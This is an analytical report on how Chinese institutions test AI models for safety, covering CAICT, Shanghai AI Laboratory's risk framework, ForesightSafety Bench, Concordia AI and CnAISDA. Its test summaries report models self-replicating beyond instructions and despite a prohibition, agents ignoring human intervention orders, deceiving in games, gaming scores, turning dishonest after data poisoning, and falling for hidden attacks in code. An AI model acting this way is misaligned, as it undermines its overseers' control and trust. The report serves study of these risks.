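The signatories' promises cover six areas: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing in these areas. A public website presents 43 of their practices, including how they organise their safety teams, what risks they accept, how they run red-team tests and how they respond to emergencies.

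The companies disclosed an average of fewer than three practices each, across six areas. A customer could learn something about how a company works from these entries, but the companies chose what to disclose, and no one has independently tested their claims. CAICT suggests that such testing could in future ensure that the disclosures are true and that the measures work.

CAICT restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, this time under the name of CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety. According to AI Frontiers, the new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed in December but was not among the signatories of the new version.

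Nobody has publicly established why the company was absent. It may have objected to the additions, wanted to avoid an event aimed at foreigners, or not bothered to take part. Its absence doesn't show that it withdrew from the original commitments, but a leading Chinese developer was able to stay out of an official safety initiative without any obvious penalty. Keeping its models out of CAICT's tests was harder, because anyone can download and evaluate an open model, and two of them were in the coding round that same month.

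### What a certificate is worth

CAICT has several jobs that depend on the AI industry's growth. In June 2026 it began setting up an alliance working group on services that sell tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. The 22 organisations working with it include Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and the three big state telecoms companies. In May it launched tests of how well AI platforms handle marketing and customer service. In January it published both its report on safety governance and a report on how the AI industry is developing.

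MIIT, which wants the industry to grow, was also involved in writing the January safety report. ChinAI notes that the four people behind the report come from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. The foreword thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, among others, for their help.

If the tests are voluntary, a company can enter only the products it expects to do well. CAICT needs companies to return for the next round, so it has reason to avoid tests that most companies would fail. After a few rounds, the certificates could be accurate and still cover only what companies can already do.

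CAICT has published many unfavorable results, and these are the best evidence that it does more than flatter its customers. It rated 11 of 15 coding models medium or high risk and found serious rates of hallucination in all the language models it tested. It could have chosen easier tests or withheld the results. Companies continue to take part, and they presumably learn about faults they can fix.

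However, the coding results support this reply less strongly than they first appear to. The models were open, so CAICT could test them without their makers' consent. A poor result for a closed model that a company had entered voluntarily would be stronger evidence. CAICT also withholds most of the names, so a bad result does the company little harm.

CAICT can also benefit from bad news, because more companies want a certificate when people hear that AI products have dangerous faults. But it would probably lose participants if it named the products that failed. These two incentives would lead to alarming overall figures with few names attached, which is largely what CAICT has published. There is no particular reason to doubt the figures, but they don't show that CAICT would stand up to a large company.

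The same incentives help explain why CAICT has tested cyberattacks more thoroughly than any other frontier risk. A bank choosing a coding model wants to know whether the model writes faulty software, and the same tests can show whether it will write malware. MIIT and the security ministries also care about hacking.

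## Experiments on catastrophic risks at state-backed laboratories

Chinese researchers have tested models for weapons knowledge, deception and self-replication, although no official standard is known to require such tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory published results in July 2025 and February 2026, and a group of Beijing institutes linked to Zeng Yi published another large set in 2026. Few customers would also ask for a model to be certified against self-replication, so this work is the best evidence so far that some researchers in the state system test models because they fear what advanced AI may do.

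### Red lines and yellow lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) then applied it to 18 models.

The method starts with three things: where people will deploy a model, who or what could cause harm, and which of the model's capabilities would make the harm possible. Testers combine these into threat scenarios. A red line marks an outcome that the laboratory considers intolerable. A yellow line is an early warning, and it marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. The two lines create three zones:

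- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is lower.

All 18 models were in the green or yellow zone. The laboratory found that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattacks, for persuasion and for collusion, in which several AI agents work together on a fraud.

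*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the results on 15 February 2026. It lists 13 newer models and covers five of the original seven areas.

| Area | Zone in 2025 | Main result in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Green for all models | Best score 0.335 out of 1 |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Not updated |
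| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most models | Models moved another model's opinion in 82–99% of attempts |
| Deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | A little bad training data made models dishonest on other subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Green for all models | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | 7 of 21 model variants set up a separate copy of their service at least once |
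| Collusion | No zone | Not updated |

The summary table in the 2026 edition has no column for zones, and the conclusions describe current risks only as "manageable". This is a loss, because the zones were the part that specified what a developer should do. The framework is still in use and has reached version 1.5, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites.

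The missing update matters most for biology and chemistry, where Shanghai AI Laboratory was least sure of its result in 2025. It said then that it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment before claiming more. Britain's AI Security Institute has meanwhile found, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. In September 2026, China's AI regulator flagged the risks of combining AI and biology, according to *AI Safety in China*. Shanghai AI Laboratory may have run new tests and kept the results private, which would be defensible on this subject.

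The laboratory says its work follows an "AI-45° Law", under which safety should advance in step with capability, forming a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. This closely resembles the official message about balancing development and *anquan*. However, the law doesn't help a tester decide where to put a yellow line, because capability and safety have no common unit.

### Cyberattacks, from threat to score

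In its cyberattack tests, the laboratory considers whether a model could help an unskilled person carry out an attack and whether it could run a whole attack by itself.

The laboratory uses puzzles from CyBench, an American benchmark, to measure how much help a person might get from a model. In each puzzle, the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Models solved puzzles of low and medium difficulty but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered when their first approach went wrong.

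The laboratory tests autonomous attacks with PACEbench, a benchmark of 32 simulated environments of four kinds. An AI agent gets up to five attempts at each, and the final score is a weighted average.

| Target | Environments | Weight | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vulnerable machine | 17 | 0.2 | 0.590 |
| Several machines, usually with safe ones among them | 7 | 0.3 | 0.370 |
| A chain of machines, each reached through the one before | 5 | 0.3 | 0.133 |
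| A machine behind an up-to-date firewall | 3 | 0.2 | 0.333 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had or shared the best score on all four. Its overall score was 0.2 × 0.590 + 0.3 × 0.370 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333, or about 0.335. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came next with 0.280, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190.

The models did worse as the targets became more realistic. Many agents that could break into a single machine wasted their effort on safe machines when they had to search a network. Some got into the first machine of the most complex chain, but none reached the end. That seems to conflict with the score of 0.133 for chains. The laboratory's formula implies that each of the five chains counted as a success or a failure, which would allow only multiples of 0.2, so the laboratory probably gave partial credit.

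Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table gives Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333, which means one success in three. The sentence may be left over from an earlier version, since the same chapter's conclusion mentions seven models and the table has ten. If the sentence is right, Claude's overall score should be about 0.269 and GPT-5.2's about 0.213, though the order of the leading models would stay the same. The discrepancy still matters because it leaves unclear whether any of the models can get through a working defence by itself, which is among the most important things a cyber test can establish.

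The 2026 chapter also sets no score at which a model would cross the yellow line. The laboratory instead relies on judgement to conclude that the threat of advanced autonomous attacks remains low, which amounts to a green result. An average score would be a poor threshold, because a model that beat all three firewalls and failed at everything else would score only 0.2, well below GPT-5.2, but would probably worry a hospital's security staff more.

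Five attempts is also a low limit. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into a machine on each independent try would have about a 41% chance of succeeding within five tries, but would almost certainly succeed within 50. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have drawn out everything the models can do, and that a determined attacker might prompt them more skilfully. Their finding that no agent could complete a long attack was soon out of date, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later.

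The laboratory did test a defence in which one AI agent attacked a system and reported how it got in, a second agent repaired the code, and the two repeated this for five rounds. By the end, 90% of the repairs stopped the attack and left the service working. When agents only cooperated on repairs, up to 60% of the repairs broke the service. Companies would want this tool regardless of their views on catastrophic risk.

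### Persuasion

Persuasion was the only area in which the laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone in 2025. Its researchers had models discuss nine controversial topics with people and found that the more capable models generally changed more people's minds.

The 2026 edition tested whether ten newer models could change another model's opinion. Their success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%, but any shift in the intended direction, however small, counted as success. In a separate test, the models tried to influence how other models voted, and succeeded between 65.3% and 94.4% of the time. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest rate for opinions and the highest for votes, so the two tests evidently don't measure a single general ability to persuade.

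Results from model audiences are weak evidence of how people would respond. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rates partly to models' tendency to go along with whoever is talking to them.

As a remedy, they trained two Qwen models on 9,566 records of human behaviour so that the models would hold on to their opinions. They report that this reduced the average shift in opinion by 62% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one, though their listed figures for the smaller model give a reduction closer to 60%. The training would help an AI agent resist a scammer, but it does not protect a voter from a persuasive chatbot, which is the danger that put models in the yellow zone.

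### Deception and unsafe habits

The 2025 tests of deception examined whether models say things they don't believe when under pressure and whether they deliberately perform badly in evaluations. In 2026 the laboratory studied how a model might become deceptive by accident. It found that if just 1–5% of the examples used to fine-tune a model were bad, the model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only a little. This is a good reason to introduce routine tests for contaminated training data, which a CAC official said China lacked.

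The laboratory also changed what it tests under "uncontrolled AI research and development". In 2025 it tested whether models appeared to accept a goal during development while secretly pursuing another. In 2026 it studied agents that remember past tasks and collect tools. It found that these agents learned shortcuts that improved their scores but left the people they were meant to serve worse off.

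Warning agents about unsafe code helped some models much more than others. When agents used outside code containing hidden attacks, the attacks succeeded 82–95% of the time. After the researchers added a warning to treat such code as potentially unsafe, the rate fell to about 3% for Gemini-3-Pro and Claude and 21% for GPT-5.2, but stayed at 60% or more for Grok-4 and all six Chinese models. This pattern is close to Adam Gleave's ranking of how hard it is to bypass different companies' safeguards. The results come from a Chinese state-backed laboratory, which had no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad.

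A result about self-modifying agents is more reassuring but weaker. The laboratory let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, during which they could rewrite the file containing their basic instructions. It then gave four models one agent's rewritten file, from an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1. All four became slightly harder to trick with hidden instructions.

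The test had only 30 cases, and for two of the models the improvement came from a single case. Three of the four models were also using instructions that another model had written. Liu and colleagues point out that Moltbook was full of posts about security at the time, so the agents may simply have read a lot of good advice, and they could easily have got worse on a forum run by scammers.

### Self-replication

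For the 2026 edition, the laboratory told an agent to keep an online service running while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. The agent could add copies to the existing installation, where the process would keep removing them, or set up a separate installation that the process didn't touch, which the laboratory calls an escape.

Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one extra copy in some runs, but only seven set up a separate installation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, set one up most often, in 70% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 20% of runs and created far more copies than the task needed. All the percentages are multiples of ten, so each variant probably had ten runs, and a difference between 70% and 40% may be only three runs.

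"Escape" is a strong word for this, because the agent had orders to keep the service available and making a separate copy was the correct way to do that. The experiment is good evidence that some models can copy a service without step-by-step help, but much weaker evidence that a model would copy itself against its operators' wishes. The excessive copying is perhaps more worrying, since nobody had asked for it. In some of the laboratory's earlier tests, the threat of shutdown also led models to start copying again despite a prohibition.

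These results are also old. The newest models tested are from May 2025, nearly nine months before publication, and none of the 13 newer models in the February 2026 edition appears in the results.

### ForesightSafety Bench

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, tested a much wider range of risks. The benchmark has 20 categories divided into 94 narrower ones, in three layers:

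- Seven "fundamental" categories. Six are about harmful content, such as hate, false information and privacy violations. The other is risky behaviour by AI agents, which includes ignoring an order to stop.
- Five "extended" categories: robots, AI used in science, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks.
- Eight industrial categories, among them healthcare, finance, education and government services.

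Catastrophic and existential risk is only one of the benchmark's 20 categories, though the benchmark also covers dangerous biology and chemistry under AI in science. Eight categories cover particular industries, so it would be as useful to an official promoting AI in hospitals as to someone worried about extinction. That breadth may be deliberate, since Beijing's industry bureau supervises Beijing-AISI, the lead institute.

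The paper lists five affiliations, including the superalignment laboratory, a group at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and an organisation called Long-term AI. Zeng belongs to all five, so the paper is the work of one network of researchers and shouldn't count as agreement among five institutions.

The researchers tested 22 models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, first with ordinary prompts and then with five methods of bypassing safeguards. Nearly all the models did well in tests on harmful content and in the industrial categories. They did much worse in tests on agents, science, robots, social manipulation and existential risk. In some tasks, agents fixed on a goal and disregarded human orders to intervene. Some models deceived other players in strategic games without being prompted to, and models sometimes gave restricted knowledge in response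 to ordinary-looking scientific questions.

Tong and colleagues think developers have trained models heavily on older, well-known risks, and that models have learned to avoid forbidden words without understanding the intention behind a request. Their view is plausible and fits what the compulsory chatbot test rewards.

In the overall ranking of 18 models, Claude models were the safest, with DeepSeek and GPT models level with or close behind them. Attacks changed the order considerably. Llama models that had looked safe under direct questions became several times more likely to give harmful answers, and sometimes far more. Claude models stayed about as safe under attack, and in a few cases did slightly better.

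Tong and colleagues rank DeepSeek high, although Gleave ranked Chinese models low. His ranking covered only safeguards, whereas theirs combines 20 categories, many of them about content that the law requires Chinese developers to control.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, was less safe on many measures than the ordinary V3.2. The researchers see this as support for a trade-off between reasoning and safety. One pair of models isn't much evidence for a general trade-off, and DeepSeek may have done less safety training on Speciale. The difference does show that safety results for one version of a model can't be assumed to hold for another.

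A ranking also lacks a warning threshold like the yellow line, so it can show which of 18 models is safest without showing that any of them is safe enough.

### Do the independent results agree?

Concordia AI publishes the most useful comparison through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform launched with a report on the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Concordia argued that it was needed because developers' self-assessments lack common standards and outside checks, and one-off tests by others don't follow changes over time.

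The second criticism also applies to the Shanghai laboratory, which added 17 environments to PACEbench and switched to a new set of models between its two reports. Readers therefore cannot use the cyber scores to measure how much the danger grew.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In August it reported in *AI Safety in China* that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This result is much more worrying than the Shanghai laboratory's assessment of "manageable" five months earlier. Both could be right, because the models changed in between. Part of the rise could also come from the new version, if Concordia changed its tests or how it calculates the indices. Its threshold also may not match the laboratory's yellow line.

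The state-backed and independent tests agree more closely on which safeguards are weak. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control had stagnated. Tong and colleagues found nearly the same split, with good results on harmful content and poor ones on agents that ignore human intervention. Liu and colleagues found that agents kept unsafe habits even after explicit warnings. The three groups used different tests but reached similar conclusions about loss of control, a risk that CAICT ranks fairly low.

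Concordia is a social enterprise that calls itself independent, and there is no sign that an official chooses its tests. But it wrote the Shanghai framework jointly with Shanghai AI Laboratory and collaborated on the 2025 report. It has also joined TC260's working group on AI safety, which the laboratory's director chairs. Concordia and the laboratory share ideas about which risks to measure and how, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Concordia's agreement with the Beijing group.

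### Borrowed tools

The laboratories depend on both Chinese and foreign tools. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory mostly used OpenCompass for its general tests of ability. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* counts OpenCompass among the laboratory's own contributions to evaluation. The laboratory used Inspect, a free tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, for tests in which models had to use software or carry out several steps. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to prepare the human data for its training against persuasion.

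Sharing tools makes Chinese and foreign results easier to compare, and a laboratory that uses Inspect doesn't have to spend a year writing its own version. Borrowed questions have a greater drawback than borrowed software because the questions reflect their writers' concerns. For example, a foreign benchmark might leave out an attack on a Chinese payment system.

Tong and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for relying too heavily on recycled questions, but their own benchmark partly does the same. They built the harmful-content set by surveying and combining existing datasets, and several headings in the section on agents, such as reward hacking and negative side effects, come from research at American and British laboratories in 2016 and 2017. The benchmark is on GitHub, where outsiders can check it and developers can prepare their models for it.

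Chinese laboratories are also building more of their own tools. In May 2026 BAAI released FlagSafe, a platform it made with universities and two institutes of the Academy of Sciences. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists the platform's three subjects as attacking models, defending them and examining their inner workings. Examining inner workings could be valuable because a model that recognises a test may change its answers, but what happens inside it would be harder to disguise. Outside testers can do this only with models whose weights they can obtain.

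### Testing after release

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models that were already available, with cut-off dates of 10 July 2025 and 31 January 2026. It published results for the 11 December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 about nine weeks after that date. That is quick for a research paper, but millions of people may have used a popular model by then.

The timing makes the red zone hard to act on. A developer whose model is in the red zone is supposed to suspend development or deployment, but anyone could download 13 of the 18 models in 2025. If one of those had crossed a red line, its developer could have stopped offering it but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. The laboratory also has no power to order a suspension.

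The laboratory builds InternLM, so it could test at least that family of models before release. InternLM is not among the 18 models in the 2025 report or the 13 in the 2026 edition. The laboratory may test it privately, or may consider it too far from the frontier to matter. Publishing a zone for its own model before release would still be an easy way to show how the framework is meant to work.

None of these results is known to have delayed a release. But Chinese developers have begun to restrict some models. According to *AI Safety in China*, GLM-5.3 was released in stages in September 2026, and by late October Kimi restricted its use for cyber offence. Neither step is known to be connected to the laboratories' tests.

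Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, has since worked with Concordia on managing the risks of models that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.AI. The collaboration suggests that a developer will work on these risks with an organisation that has no official power over it, though Concordia will have to be careful when it grades Z.AI's models.

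## What interviews and paper counts show about who sets the agenda

Test results rarely show who chose what a laboratory would test. It could have been a director, an official, or a student who had read a paper from abroad. Interviews with the people involved and counts of what Chinese scientists publish may help to answer this.

Singer and colleagues produced the most detailed interview study of CnAISDA for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Carnegie published the study in June 2025, when CnAISDA was four months old, so it covers the network's origins better than its achievements.

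### A network that mainly faces abroad

CnAISDA has no testing programme of its own. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China in international AI discussions, including talks with other countries' AI safety institutes, and also advised the government. It appeared to have no separate staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Its members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Several of them test models under their own names rather than CnAISDA's.

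Membership doesn't commit these bodies to a common view of which risks matter. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for self-replication, for example, while CAICT ranks loss of control fairly low. Singer and colleagues think the loose structure suits the Party because it lets the Party avoid choosing a winner among rival institutes and leaves officials free to regulate later as they like. Officials who wanted a national programme of frontier testing would probably have built a tighter structure.

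The network's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. The document that CnAISDA presented at its launch also differs between the two languages. The English text calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warning of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The difference matters to evaluators because a threshold requires someone to run a test and decide which score is too high. But it may just be loose translation, since the Chinese text is more specific elsewhere. It proposes an international expert group on "testing and evaluation" of risks, where the English has only "assessment".

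### Tsinghua's well-connected experts

CnAISDA's listed address and phone number are both at Tsinghua, and so are three of the people who did most to promote it:

- Andrew Yao is a computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. He helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
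- Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body to the science ministry, which in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times.
- Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who runs Tsinghua's centre for international security. CnAISDA's website doesn't name her, but she announced the network in Paris and explained it in an article for the South China Morning Post.

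Fu also defended Chinese industry in her article. Many of the leading developers of open models are Chinese, and Yoshua Bengio had warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu granted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find faults. An official could have supported her article only because he cared about growth, even if he had no worries about extinction.

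She wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found such claims credible but couldn't determine what the relationship was. They suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor, and one of its officials has since publicly confirmed government backing. That backing could still range from a budget to permission to use the name.

### From Bletchley to Paris

A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. In May 2023, several signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, China attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, which mentions possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the same summit. According to Singer and colleagues, that was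 when the Chinese experts became interested in a Chinese counterpart.

There was little public sign of one until June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference responded warmly after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. In July the Third Plenum, where Party leaders set out their plans for the next five years, adopted the goal of an AI *anquan* supervision system, but its decision didn't specify the risks. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", while an official from Jiangsu province wrote in People's Daily that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology".

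Several groups then seem to have competed to become the national institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide with a name very close to the one CnAISDA eventually took. After months without news, CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at a side event that Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted at the AI summit in Paris.

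DigiChina had noted a few days earlier that the international network of safety institutes excluded China at its start, and saw CnAISDA as a bid for inclusion. Singer and colleagues likewise conclude that the government backed it mostly to take part in global discussions. Diplomacy is therefore another reason for the state to support safety experts, besides controlling content, helping industry or fearing catastrophe. But it is a much weaker reason to pay for tests, because a delegation can attend a summit without them.

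### What CnAISDA has done since

Singer and colleagues named the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* newsletter on the event. There, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also reissued the AI Safety Commitments under its own name at the conference. The conference produced an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI found it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

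The network had therefore gained a prominent platform, but it is less clear that this changed what anyone tested. The speaker was presumably Yu Xiaohui, whose institute, CAICT, then left those weapons out of its November report.

CnAISDA's members have since built testing tools and written risk frameworks, again under their own names. Xue Lan and Shanghai AI Laboratory's Zhou Bowen spoke at a frontier safety forum during the July 2026 conference, but Concordia AI hosted it. Xi attended the conference for the first time that year. In October 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* still counted CnAISDA among organisations that are generally thinly staffed or financially opaque.

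Cooperation with foreign testers can also happen outside the network. Singapore had worked with BAAI on red teaming before the Carnegie study came out.

### How far to trust the interviews

People who helped to build CnAISDA have good reason to stress their own influence, particularly to American researchers who may write about them. Documents can confirm that a panel took place or that a member joined, but not whether an official approved the network because Yao had frightened him or because the foreign ministry wanted a representative to send to Paris. The losing bidders might have given a less flattering account of the selection, so it would be useful to know how many of them the researchers interviewed.

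In their strongest claim, Singer and colleagues suggest that the experts around CnAISDA may be influencing the thinking of Xi and the rest of the leadership. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The timing fits the claim, but the session also came three months after DeepSeek released R1, which gave the leadership other reasons to think about powerful AI. The measures also resemble what China does about floods and epidemics.

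The Communist Party may also influence the experts. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) describes articles in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that feature Zeng and Xue. Zeng said that current safety methods would probably fail with superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race towards it. He recommended Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as the way to cooperate. Xue repeated Party language about "people-centred" AI. Colville concludes that both men are aligned with the Party's plan for an international system centred on China.

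That is a fair description of their language, but any expert who wants to publish in People's Daily has to write this way. Zeng still told Party members there that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. The articles are equally weak evidence that he takes instructions and that anyone in power takes his advice.

On balance, the study makes a good case that a few experts created an institution the state found useful. It doesn't show or claim that those experts gained control over testing. According to the study, CnAISDA had yet to turn its engagement abroad into domestic policy, particularly on rigorous evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

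### What Concordia AI counts

Concordia AI has published a report called *State of AI Safety in China* each year since 2023 and keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier safety. EconoTimes reports the main figures from the July 2026 edition, and the earlier figures come from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

| Period | Papers a month |
|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 |
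| About November 2023 to early May 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

Output has almost quadrupled since early 2024, far too large an increase to be due to chance. The recent growth rate is less certain because the last two figures each cover a single month. If papers appeared at random at a steady average of 57 a month, the monthly count would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 (the square root of 57), so a month with 50 or 64 papers would not be unusual. Conference deadlines add to this variation. The 58% rise between June 2025 and April 2026 is probably real, but the true increase could easily be about 33% or 80%.

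These numbers also don't show that safety has become a bigger part of Chinese AI research, because the total number of Chinese papers on large models may have grown just as fast.

In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI included preprints and papers to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution, provided that they studied frontier models. This meant mainly large general-purpose models or AI models for science. It sorted the papers as follows:

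- Alignment covers work on controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society.
- Robustness is how well a system withstands outside interference, such as attacks.
- Systemic safety deals with wider risks involving AI, including cyberattacks, scientific misuse, deepfakes and watermarks.
- Monitoring includes evaluations that look for dangerous abilities and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's inner workings.

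Papers qualified mainly by the kind of model they studied, not by how severe the harm might be. A paper on watermarks for chatbot text could count as frontier safety, and so could FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. If the rules are still similar, the 57 papers in April 2026 were not all about weapons or loss of control, and some may have been closer to content-safety testing.

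Alignment was the most common subject in 2024, and interpretability was well behind the others. Concordia AI attributes interpretability's low number partly to the count's definition, which excluded much of this research because it uses smaller models.

### Who writes the papers

The 2026 edition lists 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, up from 11 groups in 2024. To qualify in 2024, a group needed at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on three or more papers. If that rule hasn't changed, more papers would automatically produce more key groups, so the growth in groups adds little evidence beyond the growth in papers.

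Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten, which would be about six in April 2026 if that share held. This is a lot for one institution, but a professor at the partner university may have chosen the subject of a joint paper. The remaining papers had no author from the laboratory, so it can't be setting the research agenda through its own output.

The large share of universities doesn't necessarily mean that the state isn't in charge. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents in China are generally Party officials and keep research priorities in line with national aims. This limits what a university will support, but it leaves a professor a lot of room to choose between topics such as deceptive agents and poisoned training data.

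Some of the agenda counted as Chinese is set elsewhere. The 11 key groups of 2024 included one at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and researchers based in the United States did ByteDance Research's relevant work. A shortage of independent posts probably also lowers the paper counts, since people who can't find a job in the field don't write papers in it.

Paper counts don't measure quality. Concordia AI tried to judge quality in 2024 by senior authors' honours. In eight of the 11 groups, someone had been nominated for a major conference's best-paper award or ranked among the most-cited 2% in their field. Concordia AI called these measures incomplete and lagging. They also mostly reflect earlier work on other subjects, so a well-known professor's name on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that the benchmark is good.

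Concordia isn't neutral about the papers it counts. It wrote a risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose papers are included in the count. Its chief executive also wrote a Time magazine article headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", as The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* notes, and a steep rise in papers supports that argument. However, Concordia published its dataset and counting rules with the 2024 report, so a sceptic could check the entries and remove weak ones.

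### Do researchers follow officials?

Comparing dates is a rough way to test whether researchers take their subjects from official priorities. If they do, papers on a risk should appear after officials have named it.

| Subject | Chinese research | Official attention | Who seems to have moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and deepfakes | Papers from Fudan and ByteDance by May 2024 | Rules requiring labels on synthetic content, in force from January 2023 | Officials |
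| Power-seeking AI | Tianjin University's OpenEval benchmark by May 2024 | CAICT's benchmark in April 2024 | Too close to tell |
| Attacks on AI agents | Several papers by May 2024 | A grant topic in November 2024, official warnings from February 2026 | Researchers |
| Self-replication | Published tests by 2025 | TC260's framework in September 2024 | Officials named it, researchers measured it |

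Agent safety is the clearest case of researchers taking up a topic before officials did. By May 2024, a team from Peking University and WeChat had planted hidden triggers in agents that shop online, and Tsinghua researchers had shown how to attack whole groups of agents. TC260 made agent safety a priority almost two years later.

Officials and researchers both responded when the agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026. Concordia AI recorded official warnings alongside a security framework from Tsinghua and Ant Group, an audit tool from Beijing-AISI, and a patch from CAICT and two universities. OpenClaw's popularity would explain both reactions, so their timing doesn't show that the researchers were following the state. Researchers who used the agent could learn that it leaks data without a ministry's warning.

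For watermarks the order was reversed, with the legal duty to label content coming before the research, though that duty may have created a technical problem that researchers wanted to solve anyway. TC260 raised self-replication as a concern but gave no method for measuring it. In late 2025, AI Safety in China reported new work by Chinese researchers on measuring it in agents.

A publication date also can't show why a team did the work, because the team may have started years earlier or heard about an official draft long before the public did.

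### The pull of foreign research

Chinese safety research often uses methods from abroad. The Chinese papers from 2023 and 2024 included an improvement on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to follow written principles, and attacks on Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The Cognitive Revolution describes a more recent event in China where research presentations showed the logos of METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute to credit them as prior work and inspiration. Speakers said they hoped to become like two Western research hubs, Constellation and LISA in London.

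That audience had chosen to attend an event on AI safety, so it was probably more internationally minded than the staff of the average Chinese laboratory. The database has a different bias, because Concordia based its research categories on those of Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. Chinese research that didn't fit these categories would be hard to see in a breakdown by topic.

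Foreign influence explains the frontier papers better than official priorities do. Their tests for power-seeking, deception and resistance to shutdown closely resemble work in Britain and the United States, and no Chinese standard is known to require them. The researchers' concern may still be sincere, since scientists everywhere take up questions from papers they admire. But if British or American researchers changed their focus, Chinese researchers could change what they test without any decision by their government.

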